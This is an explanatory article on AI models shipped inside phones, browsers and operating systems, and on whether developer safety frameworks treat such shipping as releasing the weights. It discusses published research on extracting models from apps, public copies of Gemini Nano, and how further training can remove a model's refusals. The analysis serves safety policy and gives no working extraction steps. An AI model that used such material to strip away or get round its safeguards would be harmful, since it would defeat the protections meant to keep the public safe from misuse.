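# Device-shipped AI models in developer safety frameworks and release policy

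## Models shipped inside apps, browsers and operating systems

A device-shipped AI model runs on the user's own phone or computer, from a file that arrives with an app, a web browser or an operating system. The chatbots most people know instead send the user's question to a data center, where a model answers it. Device-shipped models handle simpler tasks, such as summarizing notifications, rewriting emails, transcribing speech and flagging suspected scam pages, often without a network connection. Google, Apple and Microsoft each distribute such models as part of products that people buy or install for other reasons.

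Shipping a model inside an app, browser or operating system matters for AI safety because each device then holds a full copy of the model. AI developers have published policies on how they will handle models with dangerous abilities, but many of the protections in those policies work only while the model stays on the developer's own machines. A model inside a phone is hard to classify under these policies because the public has copies of it, even though the company may never have published it.

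Phones have included small specialized models for years. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis, lists 320 model files on one test device running iOS 26.1, most of which do a single narrow job such as speech synthesis, search ranking or power management. A language model will attempt any task a user can describe, and this generality is why policies about dangerous capabilities can apply to it.

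### What the file contains

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. Answering a request is a separate step called inference. The program converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

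Anyone who has a model's weights and a compatible program can run the model without the developer's knowledge or permission. They can also train it further, which can undo earlier training, including the training that made it refuse certain requests. Who holds the weights is therefore important in safety policy. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer deliberately offers for download. With a device-shipped model, the company delivers the weights so that a product will work, and it may never offer them as a separate download.

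### One request by two routes

Suppose a user asks an app to summarize a long email. If the model is hosted, the app sends the text to the developer's servers, along with a key or account name that identifies the customer. The servers can run one filter on the text before it reaches the model and another on the summary before it goes back to the user. The user never receives the model's weights, and the developer can keep a record of the whole exchange.

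A developer that hosts its model can see each request, the reply and the account behind them, and can compare them with the customer's earlier requests. It can block a reply, close the account or change the model. If testers find that a certain phrasing gets around the refusals, the developer can add a filter or put a corrected version on its servers, and every customer gets the fix whether they want it or not. These protections are called server-side safeguards, and they work only while the developer hosts the model.

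Hosts do not always use all of these powers. Apple runs its larger models on a system called Private Cloud Compute and promises that nobody, including Apple, can store or access users' data there. That promise rules out much of the monitoring that other hosts do. Apple still keeps the weights of those models off customers' devices and can replace a server model without updating the devices.

On a Windows laptop, an app can summarize the same email with Phi Silica, the small language model that Microsoft builds into Windows. The app passes the text to Windows, which runs the model on the laptop's own chip and returns the summary to the app. Microsoft's *Phi Silica Transparency Note* states that no prompts or outputs go to Microsoft or any third party during this process. Microsoft therefore does not see a user try forty wordings of a request that the model should refuse, and it receives no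 requests that it could use to identify an account to suspend.

Windows offers a content filter that runs locally and covers four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm), and the app's developer chooses how strict each one should be. None specifically covers weapons development or hacking, two of the abilities that most worry people who write AI safety policies. Microsoft warns that the filters reduce but don't eliminate the risk of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. It also tells app developers to build a kill switch that can turn the feature off quickly, to track how often the filters trigger, and to avoid logging prompts unless users consent. This advice is sensible, but it moves supervision from one company that can see all the traffic to many app makers who each see little or none of it.

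Suppliers keep considerable control over a model after it ships. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser checks for a new version of its model at startup, downloads the complete replacement in the background and switches over without a pause. Chrome deletes the model if disk space runs low, if an employer's policy disables the feature, or if the user has failed other eligibility conditions for 30 days. Microsoft also delivers new versions of Phi Silica automatically through Windows Update (Microsoft, 2026). A company that discovers a flaw can therefore correct it on most devices in ordinary use. However, the correction doesn't reach usable weights that someone has copied out of the product, and the people most likely to copy them include those the correction was meant to stop.

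### Making a model small enough

Developers use two techniques to fit a capable model on a phone. Distillation trains a small model to match a large model's answers on many examples, or its probabilities for each next word, which carry more information than the answer alone. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the developer rounds every weight to one of a few levels and accepts some loss of precision. Apple limits this loss with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model adjusts to it.

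A model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, but only 1.5 GB at 4 bits (half a byte). The iPhone 15 Pro has 8 GB of working memory for everything it does, so the 4-bit version is practical but the 16-bit version hardly is. Apple designed its earlier on-device model, which has roughly 3 billion weights, to run on that phone, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The same survey gives the practical size on 2026 flagship phones as up to about 4 billion weights in 4-bit form, which is 2 GB by the same arithmetic.

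A model's advertised size can understate the storage it needs. The "E" in the names of Google's small Gemma 4 models stands for "effective" parameters, and Google lists the E4B version at 4.5 billion effective parameters but 8 billion with embeddings. Embeddings are large lookup tables that add little computation, but the device still has to store them. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 4 GB with embeddings and 2.25 GB without them.

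Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced model gets around the memory limit by keeping its full set of weights in the phone or computer's flash storage, alongside photos and apps. The model has 20 billion weights, which at 4 bits each would take 10 GB. When a prompt arrives, a small part of the model selects the groups of weights the task needs, and the device loads those into working memory, so that between 1 and 4 billion are active at a time. Flash storage holds much more than working memory, so this design lets device-shipped models grow well beyond the sizes that were practical a year or two ago.

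A small model may inherit abilities from a much larger one through distillation, so file size alone is a poor guide to what a shipped model can do, and a developer has to test it. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) describes Apple's current models as distilled from Google's Gemini models, without identifying which. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* (2026) says that users of the Apple models never touch Google code. The two accounts are compatible, because a distilled model has its own weights and can have its own design even when it was trained on another model's outputs.

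### The main shipped models in late 2026

Google's Gemini Nano has the best-documented reach. In April 2026, *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) reported a reach of more than 140 million Android devices. *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (ケータイ Watch, 2026), a Japanese column, places the model in high-end phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp. In late August, Google listed only seven phones with the newest version, four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables (Li, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*).

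On computers, the Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano the first time one of its AI functions is called, and a website's code can make that call without the user asking for the model. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) reports that users were annoyed to find a multi-gigabyte file named weights.bin on their machines in the spring. The installed models take up about 4 GB, and users can turn the feature off in Chrome's settings.

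Microsoft has two Phi models in its products. Phi Silica had 3.3 billion weights when Microsoft introduced it in 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft introduces Phi-Silica, a 3.3B parameter model made for Copilot+ PC NPUs*. It first ran on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with a dedicated low-power AI chip, and now also runs on some other PCs with a suitable graphics processor. The Edge browser has used Phi-4-mini. According to Microsoft's *Prompt API* documentation, websites can use that model only in preview editions of the browser.

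| Model | Size in weights | Host product | Delivery | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano on Android | Nano 4 builds on Gemma 4, whose Android sizes have 2.3 or 4.5 billion effective weights | High-end Android phones | Built into the phone, where apps share it | Over 140 million devices in April 2026, all versions together | McCullough; Google |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Variants of about 2 or 4 billion, according to hardware | Chrome | Download at first use, then background updates | Computers that pass a hardware check and have about 20 GB free | Google; Android Authority |
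| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Apple's operating systems | With the fall 2026 system releases | No device count in Apple's announcement | Apple; *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Apple's operating systems | With the fall 2026 system releases | Apple's most capable hardware only | Apple; *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* |
| Phi Silica | 3.3 billion at its 2024 introduction | Windows 11 | Windows Update on Copilot+ PCs, download on demand on others | Copilot+ PCs, and other PCs with a suitable Nvidia graphics processor | Microsoft; VentureBeat |
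| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | Edge | Download when a website first calls it | Preview editions, on machines with at least 5.5 GB of graphics memory | Microsoft |

These models are general-purpose even where the visible features are narrow. A phone or laptop has no room for a separate multi-gigabyte model for each feature. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* describes the usual solution, in which several features share one base model and each adds a small set of weights that adapts it to the task. Chrome's proofreading tool works this way. Outside programmers can also use the base models directly. Apple (2025) opened its on-device model to app developers through a software framework, and Google and Microsoft offer similar programming interfaces. A developer who wants to know what a shipped model could do if misused therefore has to test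 the base model, not just features such as summarization.

Several of the models in the table have close relatives that anyone can download. The clearest case is Gemini Nano 4, which is based on Gemma 4, a model Google publishes under the permissive Apache license. Google optimizes Nano further for phones, so the two are not identical, but they are similar enough that Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, promised app developers that code written for Gemma 4 would run unchanged on phones with Gemini Nano 4. Phi-4-mini can itself be downloaded, because Microsoft publishes it with open weights. Phi Silica belongs to the older Phi-3 family, and Microsoft has published other members of that family, such as Phi-3-mini.

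Apple is the exception, because its announcement names no open-weight relative of the AFM 3 models. Open models of similar size and quality exist, and according to the hardware survey, Apple's earlier 3-billion-weight model is competitive with Qwen-3-4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But similar scores on general tests are weaker evidence of similar capabilities than a common origin is, because two models can do equally well on everyday questions and differ on questions about, say, chemistry.

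Microsoft's next generation will include both kinds. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) announced Aion 1.0 Instruct, a small text model for Windows and Edge whose weights the company planned to publish in July. It also announced Aion 1.0 Plan, a 14-billion-parameter model that is to ship as part of Windows on capable machines, but no open release for it. Microsoft built Plan to reason about what a user wants, call other software, manage files and direct other AI agents without a cloud connection, which makes it a different sort of product from a notification summarizer.

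### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections they trigger. These capabilities typically include helping with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. For each one, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level at which the policy requires stronger protections. A model might reach the biology threshold if it gives a person with little training substantial help toward making a dangerous pathogen. Staff or outside experts test the model before release. The developer can release a model below the threshold with ordinary precautions, but must put the stronger protections in place before releasing one that reaches it.

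Those stronger protections commonly come in two forms. The first is barriers to misuse, such as filters on dangerous topics, account monitoring and customer identity checks. The second is security for the weights, so that a criminal group or foreign government cannot steal them and run the model without any barriers. Both suit a model hosted on the developer's servers. On a user's device, the barriers that depend on those servers are gone, and guarding the weights against theft makes little sense once the file has been sent to millions of people. The developer can still rely on measures taken before release, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or keeping dangerous material out of its training data. It can also decide not to ship the model.

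This may hardly matter for a 3-billion-weight model that tidies up emails, since a model that small is unlikely to reach the thresholds in question. It is a greater concern for a 14-billion-weight model that can operate other software, or a 20-billion-weight model distilled from a far larger one, and device-shipped models are becoming more like these. Does putting a model on people's devices count as releasing its weights, even if the company only meant to ship a phone or a browser? If it does, does the availability of similar open models justify doing so? What should a developer never ship to devices?

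## Whether a shipped model counts as an open-weight release

Google ships Gemini Nano inside Android and Chrome and does not offer its weights as a separate download, but outsiders have been posting copies on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, since 2024. A programmer looking for a model to build on would not consider it released, because nobody outside Google has permission to redistribute it, but someone worried about criminals running it without supervision would, because copies are already available.

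A *de facto release* is a distribution that lets outsiders obtain usable weights, whether or not the developer meant to publish them. Weights are usable if the holder can run the model on hardware of their choosing, outside the product it came in. A distribution "lets" outsiders obtain the weights if the developer should expect at least one person to succeed, given how many people have the device and how hard the file is to recover. By this definition, a general-purpose model shipped to millions of phones or computers is normally a de facto release, and a developer who thinks its model is an exception ought to have evidence for that. Statutes have their own definitions, so a de facto release may not be an open release in law.

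### What the word "release" bundles together

When a developer publishes an open-weight model, the public gets the weights and a license to use, alter and share them. The developer usually supplies documentation, and the files come in a format that common tools can modify. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor what people do with it.

Shipping a model inside a product separates these properties. The phone's owner has the file but has permission only to use the product. The developer can't monitor use in detail but keeps some ability to withdraw the model through updates.

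| Property | Hosted model | Device-shipped model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of the weights | Developer | Every device owner, sometimes in encrypted form | Anyone who downloads them |
| Legal permission | To send requests | To use the product | To use, alter and share, within the license |
| Documentation | For the programming interface | Mostly for the programming interface | Usually for the model itself |
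| Ease of modification | Only what the developer allows | Easy only after someone recovers usable weights | Easy with common tools |
| Monitoring by the developer | Requests, replies and accounts | Little or none | None when people run it themselves |
| Withdrawal by the developer | At any time | From devices that take updates, but not from copies | Not from copies |

Legal permission and good documentation mostly help honest users, such as researchers who want to study a model or companies that want to build on it. A person planning a crime doesn't need a license, and missing documentation tends to slow people down without stopping them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried that it would produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless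 without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot.

The risk of misuse depends mainly on whether people can possess and modify the weights, and whether the developer can monitor use and withdraw the model. Once someone has recovered a shipped model's weights, the model is close to an open-weight model in these respects. But it lacks the permission and documentation that make open models valuable to legitimate users, so the developer can end up with much of the risk of an open release and few of the benefits.

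### The gradient of release

Researchers had already found the choice between "open" and "closed" too crude for other kinds of model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced it with six levels:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the organization, and sometimes only one team inside it, can use the system.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months.
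- **Hosted:** people use the model through a website or chat service, usually just by typing a request and reading the reply.
- **Cloud-based or API:** programmers connect their own software to the model and can sometimes fine-tune it, while the developer tracks their activity and limits their requests.
- **Downloadable:** people get the model itself.
- **Fully open:** people also get everything else, including the training data and code.

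A device-shipped model has features of three of these levels. Phone users type something and read the result, as with hosted access. App developers get a programming interface much like the cloud-based kind, but without the tracking. The weights are on the user's own hardware, as with a downloadable model. For safety purposes, the downloadable level fits best, because what a determined user can do depends on where the weights are.

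Solaiman allows for gated downloadable models, where the developer decides who may have the files. A shipped model's gate is technical, consisting of file formats, encryption and access controls. Solaiman considers gates on downloads unreliable because the developer can't tell whether an approved user passes the weights to someone else, but still thinks they are useful as a barrier. Even hosting didn't protect the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI offered it on its own servers in 2022 before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

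Solaiman notes that ordinary consumer hardware can't run the largest downloadable models, so someone who has the file may still be unable to use it. Size isn't a barrier for device-shipped models, since their makers design them for consumer hardware.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) extend this point to access more broadly. They argue that availability is only a starting condition, and that what people can do with a model also depends on resourcing (the hardware and money it takes to run), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill required) and utility (whether it handles the user's language, for example, or accepts long documents). Anybody may download Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, but few people can run it at home. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running it locally takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about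 $200,000 before servers.

A phone model has almost the opposite profile. Its resourcing cost is close to zero because the user already owns the hardware. It is very easy to use inside the product but awkward to use outside it, at least until someone recovers the weights and explains how to run them. Solaiman and colleagues list the difficulty of monitoring powerful on-device models among the risks of access. They also observe that with wider access, more people benefit, more people might do harm, and managing both takes more work. By that measure, Gemini Nano's reach is very wide, even if only a tiny fraction of phone owners could ever extract it.

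Shevlane's account of structured access helps explain what a company is attempting when it ships a model without publishing it. A model is both a tool people can use and a file of information they can copy. Structured access gives people the tool but withholds the information they would need to alter or reproduce it. When the model is on the user's own machine, this depends on the user being unable to extract information they already have. Shevlane accepts that a developer can try this by disguising the model and making it resist retraining, but thinks cloud services do it much better.

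### The argument for treating shipping as release

The case for calling this a de facto release rests on four premises:

1. Anyone can obtain a device that carries the model.
2. Some of those people can recover usable weights from it.
3. One public copy is enough to give everyone else access.
4. Nobody can recall the copies once they circulate.

If all four are true, shipping a model gives someone determined to misuse it roughly what publishing it would, with some delay and inconvenience.

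The reasoning is older than language models. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees, applied it to music, films and software when most people still connected to the internet by slow modem. The paper assumed that any widely distributed object reaches some users in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if this is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link those people. It concluded that no copy-protection system would fully protect popular material. Because the argument applies only to objects people are interested in copying, a weak model that summarizes notifications may stay uncopied because nobody wants it, which tells a developer little about what would happen to a more capable one.

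For mass-market products, it is safest to assume that anyone can obtain a device. Chrome is free, and ordinary shops sell the phones. The newest models run only on recent hardware, and Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026) lists 12 GB of memory among the requirements for Google's most advanced phone features. But a misuser needs only one suitable device, and can buy a phone without the vetting that a developer could apply to a customer who wanted access to a dangerous capability on its servers.

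One public copy is enough, provided people can find it. A 2 GB file is small by current standards and easy to copy. But Biddle and colleagues describe how copyright owners shut down early music sites and then Napster, a file-sharing service, because each depended on a central server or index that a court could reach. Model-sharing websites are similarly centralized, and Solaiman and colleagues mention removing weights from them as a way to limit malicious access. Takedowns could therefore make a leaked model hard for a casual misuser to find. They would be less effective against a patient one, and would have no effect on a criminal group or foreign government that recovered the weights for itself and never posted them.

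The premise that copies can't be recalled is nearly always true of information. Shevlane lists this and the ease of passing information on among the main objections to controlling technology by selective disclosure. Developers often learn what a model can do only after many people have used it, so they decide to release it, the decision they most need to be able to reverse, when they know least about it. The remaining premise, that the weights can be recovered from a device, is an empirical question.

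### How often outsiders recover shipped models

In the best-known measurement, *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 popular Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and identified 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% of those in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

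The team then tried a deliberately simple attack on 82 of the encrypted models to find out what a knowledgeable but not exceptional attacker could do. In most cases they couldn't get the app to run its AI function, often because it required a local phone number or bank account. The function ran in 29 cases, and the team recovered 18 models. The paper reports a success rate of 66%, but 18 is 62% of 29 and 22% of all 82. Sun and colleagues treat the results as a conservative estimate of the problem.

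They also contacted 12 of the affected companies, and five replied. Two of the five had no practical way to protect their models. One of the two was waiting for hardware that could do it securely, and the other assumed that malicious users might eventually obtain some of the model's data but could not make practical use of it.

These rates don't transfer directly to Gemini Nano or Apple's models. The recovered models were used for tasks such as recognizing faces and reading bank cards, and the largest was 20 MB, a small fraction of the size of a phone's language model. Their owners were mostly app makers and their suppliers. Google, Apple and Microsoft control the operating system and, in some cases, the chip, so they can protect their models better if they choose to.

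*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, also cites a success rate of 48.81% for recovering models from app packages, or 33.83% when each distinct model is counted once. It also describes DeMistify, an automated tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps (82.73%). Like the 2020 study, these tests covered apps in general. A high success rate against apps whose developers did little to protect their models is weak evidence about a product whose maker tried hard to protect its model.

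There are also reasons to be cautious about the research on attacks. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks and defenses on real-world models and found that both may perform worse than originally reported. Many of the projects were not open source or could not be reproduced in practice. A later survey whose title also begins with *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many attacks on phone models rely on strong assumptions about how the app deploys its model. It also describes the defenses as partial and costly.

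For language models, the public copies of Gemini Nano are more direct evidence than any of these rates. Two Hugging Face repositories from about mid-2024 each list a 1.78 GB weights file under the model's name. A page titled *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, still online in July 2026, attributes its copy to a test edition of the browser. SanFengLee's repository *gemini-nano-from-chrome* apparently dates from January 2026. The descriptions are the posters' own, and some posters may have reposted the same file, so there may be fewer separate recoveries than postings. One recovery is enough for the argument, though, and it happened when the model was still new to desktop computers.

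The survival of these copies is weaker evidence that takedowns fail, because Google may never have asked for their removal. It would have had little safety reason to ask, since the model is so small.

### The chance of at least one leak

A developer might reply that hardly anyone would bother to extract a model, and that even skilled people would usually fail. A small individual chance can still produce a large collective one. Suppose 10,000 people are capable of recovering a shipped model, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of actually doing so and posting the weights. The chance that any one person does not leak the model is 0.9995. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that nobody does is 0.9995 multiplied by itself 10,000 times:

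P(no leak) = 0.9995^10,000 ≈ 0.007

P(at least one leak) = 1 − 0.007 ≈ 99%

On average, five of the 10,000 would post a copy. The numbers are invented, but they show how hard the developer's task is. To hold the chance of a leak to 1% with the same 10,000 people, the developer would have to reduce each person's chance of posting a copy to about one in a million. Reducing the number of capable people would also lower the chance of a leak. With each person's chance left at its original level, it would be 39% for 1,000 people and 5% for 100.

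The calculation treats each person's attempt as independent, but everyone faces the same protection. If nobody can find a flaw in it, all 10,000 people fail, and if someone does find one, they may tell the rest. Sun and colleagues found a clear case of shared failure. Other apps used the 18 models they recovered, with the same protection, so the recovery affected 347 apps in total. People's motives are also linked, because a model with a frightening or exciting reputation attracts many attempts at once, while a dull one attracts none.

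Shared protection can considerably change the overall chance of a leak. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can break the protection, and a 50% chance that it has a flaw which gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model. Each person's average chance is still 1 in 2,000. But a leak is almost certain if the protection is flawed and impossible if it is sound, so the overall chance is about 50% instead of 99%.

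That is better for the developer, but still far too high for a model that would be dangerous if misused. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the developer needs to know how many people might try and how determined they are, which is hard to estimate before launch. If all copies share the same protection, most of the uncertainty is about whether that protection can be broken, and the developer can investigate this by paying specialists to attack the product before it ships. If they fail, the protection could still have a flaw, but the developer would have better evidence than its own confidence.

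### Encryption, licenses and updates

Encryption and secure hardware are the most serious reply to the argument because they affect whether people can recover the weights at all. Encrypting the file prevents casual copying, but it is a limited defense by itself. The product must decrypt the model to run it, so the means of decrypting it also reach the user's device. Secure hardware tries to address this weakness with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that other software on the device normally cannot inspect.

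Such hardware has been hard to use for AI. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with on-device models relied on graphics chips for speed, and protected environments could not easily or efficiently use those chips. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a system for running language models inside TrustZone, the protected environment on Arm chips. A simple design running a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights takes extra time and memory, which the project tries to reduce. Engineers are therefore working on protection for models of about the size that phones now carry, but it slows the models and uses more memory, which a company selling a fast, convenient feature may not want.

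In the worked example, good secure hardware might reduce the number of capable people from 10,000 to 100. That would be a real gain, but those left would be the most skilled, including people working for governments, and a safety policy for dangerous models has to take them seriously. Huang and colleagues also list watermarking among the defenses for phone models. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help an owner show where a copy came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the copy.

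Licenses deter a different group, corporations. Biddle and colleagues observed that corporations generally respect intellectual property law, partly because they don't want to be sued, and that their centralized management makes unauthorized copies easy to remove. A large company is therefore unlikely to build a product on weights extracted from someone else's phone. But Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different app companies shared a single model license, including one license that 12 companies used, and they suspected that many of these uses were illegal. One supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for an offline license, which gave companies a considerable incentive to avoid paying.

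The threat of legal action protects the developer's revenue better than it protects the public, because someone willing to use a model to build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers already risks far worse penalties than a copyright suit. A license can still make misuse less convenient, since it gives the developer grounds to demand that websites take down copies and discourages respectable companies from hosting or improving them.

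Updates replace the model for most users, but they don't change copies of the weights that someone has already made. Frequent updates may even put more versions in circulation, because people can extract each one. Releasing an update that makes the model more capable is in effect a new release decision, so the developer should test the model again before shipping it.

### Applying the definition to hard cases

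On the evidence about apps, the sensible default is to treat an encrypted language model in a popular app as a de facto release from the day it ships, even though the developer has not published the weights and may be confident in its encryption. A developer could overturn that default with strong evidence, such as secure hardware on every supported device together with a serious but unsuccessful outside attempt to defeat it. The classification concerns control of the weights, not danger, so a face-tracking model can be a de facto release even if it is of no use for building a weapon.

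A shipped model with a closely related open-weight model raises a different problem, because the two sets of weights have to be classified separately. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that Gemini Nano 4 Fast comes from Gemma 4 E2B and Gemini Nano 4 Full from Gemma 4 E4B. Gemma 4 is an open-weight release, but Google's permission to share it doesn't automatically cover Nano 4, which is a separate model. If outsiders can recover Nano 4's weights, it is also a de facto release, even if they gain little beyond what Gemma already offers.

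The twin makes recovery less likely, since few people will go to the trouble of extracting a model when they can legally download a close relative. A shipped model might therefore stay uncopied for years because of its twin rather than its protection, so a developer shouldn't take that record as proof that a model without a twin would be equally safe. Whether a twin also makes shipping harmless depends on how much risk shipping adds, which the definition doesn't settle.

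Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page describes a toolkit for teaching the company's on-device model new skills by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes up about 160 MB. Apple included the base model's files because developers need them for the training. Any member of its paid developer program could download the toolkit after accepting the terms, and could run the model on a Mac with 32 GB of memory or on a Linux machine with a suitable graphics processor. Developers needed further permission from Apple to deploy an adapter in an app, but not to train one and test it locally.

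That meets the definition even without extraction. Outsiders had usable weights on hardware they chose, along with code for altering the model's behavior, and Apple advised that 100 to 1,000 examples would be enough to teach it a basic task. In Solaiman's terms, this was gated downloadable access. It was not an open-weight release, since the terms restricted who could have the files, but a large number of people could agree to those terms.

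Apple has since closed this route. Version 26.0.0 of the toolkit is the last and does not work with the 2026 operating systems. A reply in the *Adapter Training Toolkit* thread on Apple's developer forum confirms that the company no longer supports adapters as of version 27. The new AFM 3 models therefore do not reach developers in this way, but everyone who kept the download still has the older model. Whether a model counts as a de facto release can thus change between versions, even when the product's name and the features users see stay the same.

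The last case is a model on a sealed server that a developer installs at a customer's site, for example at a bank that cannot send its data elsewhere. The weights are outside the developer's building, and the developer may see few or none of the requests. But the public can't buy the server, and the developer knows who has each one, can inspect it, and can take it back if the contract allows. For a similar reason, Biddle and colleagues excluded industrial and military secrets from their argument, which concerned objects that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users.

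A sealed server is therefore not normally a de facto release. If 50 people across all the customers had the skill and physical access to recover the weights, each with the same 1 in 2,000 chance as before, the chance of a leak would be about 2.5%. That could still be too high for a very dangerous model, and the developer would have to protect the server against theft as carefully as it protects its own data centers and limit who could buy one. If it sold the same server through resellers to thousands of small firms, it would soon lose track of who had the weights, and the server would be much more like a phone.

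## What developers' safety frameworks say about weights on users' devices

If shipping a model is a de facto release, a developer's safety framework ought to treat it as one. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published one, beginning with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google's framework is the most directly relevant to phones and browsers, because Google also ships Gemini Nano.

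None of these three frameworks discusses models that run on a user's own hardware. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's each mention the release of weights in a few places, and Anthropic's doesn't mention it. Readers have to infer how each framework would apply to a shipped model from more general terms, such as "deployment" and "theft". The answers differ between companies, and some depend on whether shipping a model counts as releasing its weights.

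### The thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for abilities that could lead to severe harm without protective measures. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A lower Tracked Capability Level covers weapons attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. The framework also sets critical levels for cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest.

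OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical covers abilities such as helping an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen.

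OpenAI may soon change this text. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, sorts its tests into High and Critical, so the framework's basic structure was still in use three months later.

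Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. Its thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI and weapons development. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

### Which models the frameworks cover

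Google's framework applies to "frontier AI models", whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". A phone model is much weaker than the Gemini models Google hosts, so on a natural reading the framework doesn't cover it. Google says it may run a lighter check on models that are not at the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The check uses factors such as a model's origin, size and scores on general tests.

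The definition also depends on how a model compares with Google's best hosted models at the time, even though the danger a model poses does not. Suppose a phone model in a few years can do everything Google's best hosted model can do today. If the hosted models have improved just as much, the phone model will still be far behind them and outside the definition. It could then be as dangerous as a model that Google once tested thoroughly, without having to go through the same tests.

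OpenAI avoids this problem by covering any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address. One example is a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as "releasing weights". Another is a distilled model, but only if it shows an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

A footnote in OpenAI's framework is especially relevant to phones because it concerns the two techniques that developers use to make models small. If a larger model did not cross the High threshold, a distilled or quantized version of it will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This is reasonable because shrinking a model rarely makes it more capable. However, the footnote doesn't cover a model distilled from one that did cross the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical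 cyber capabilities* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models had been assessed at High, not Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore couldn't use the footnote to exempt a small model distilled from Sol from extra safety measures, and would have to find out how much of Sol's hacking ability the small model had kept.

Anthropic has the widest coverage of the three. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering all the models it has publicly deployed, whatever their size. It does not define "publicly deployed", but a model inside a consumer product would surely qualify. The weakness is that the report could come out months after the model had shipped. Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, but a small phone model would be unlikely to trigger this.

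A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It covers models that meet the definitions in California and European Union law, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A small model could therefore be covered by the *Preparedness Framework* but not by the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

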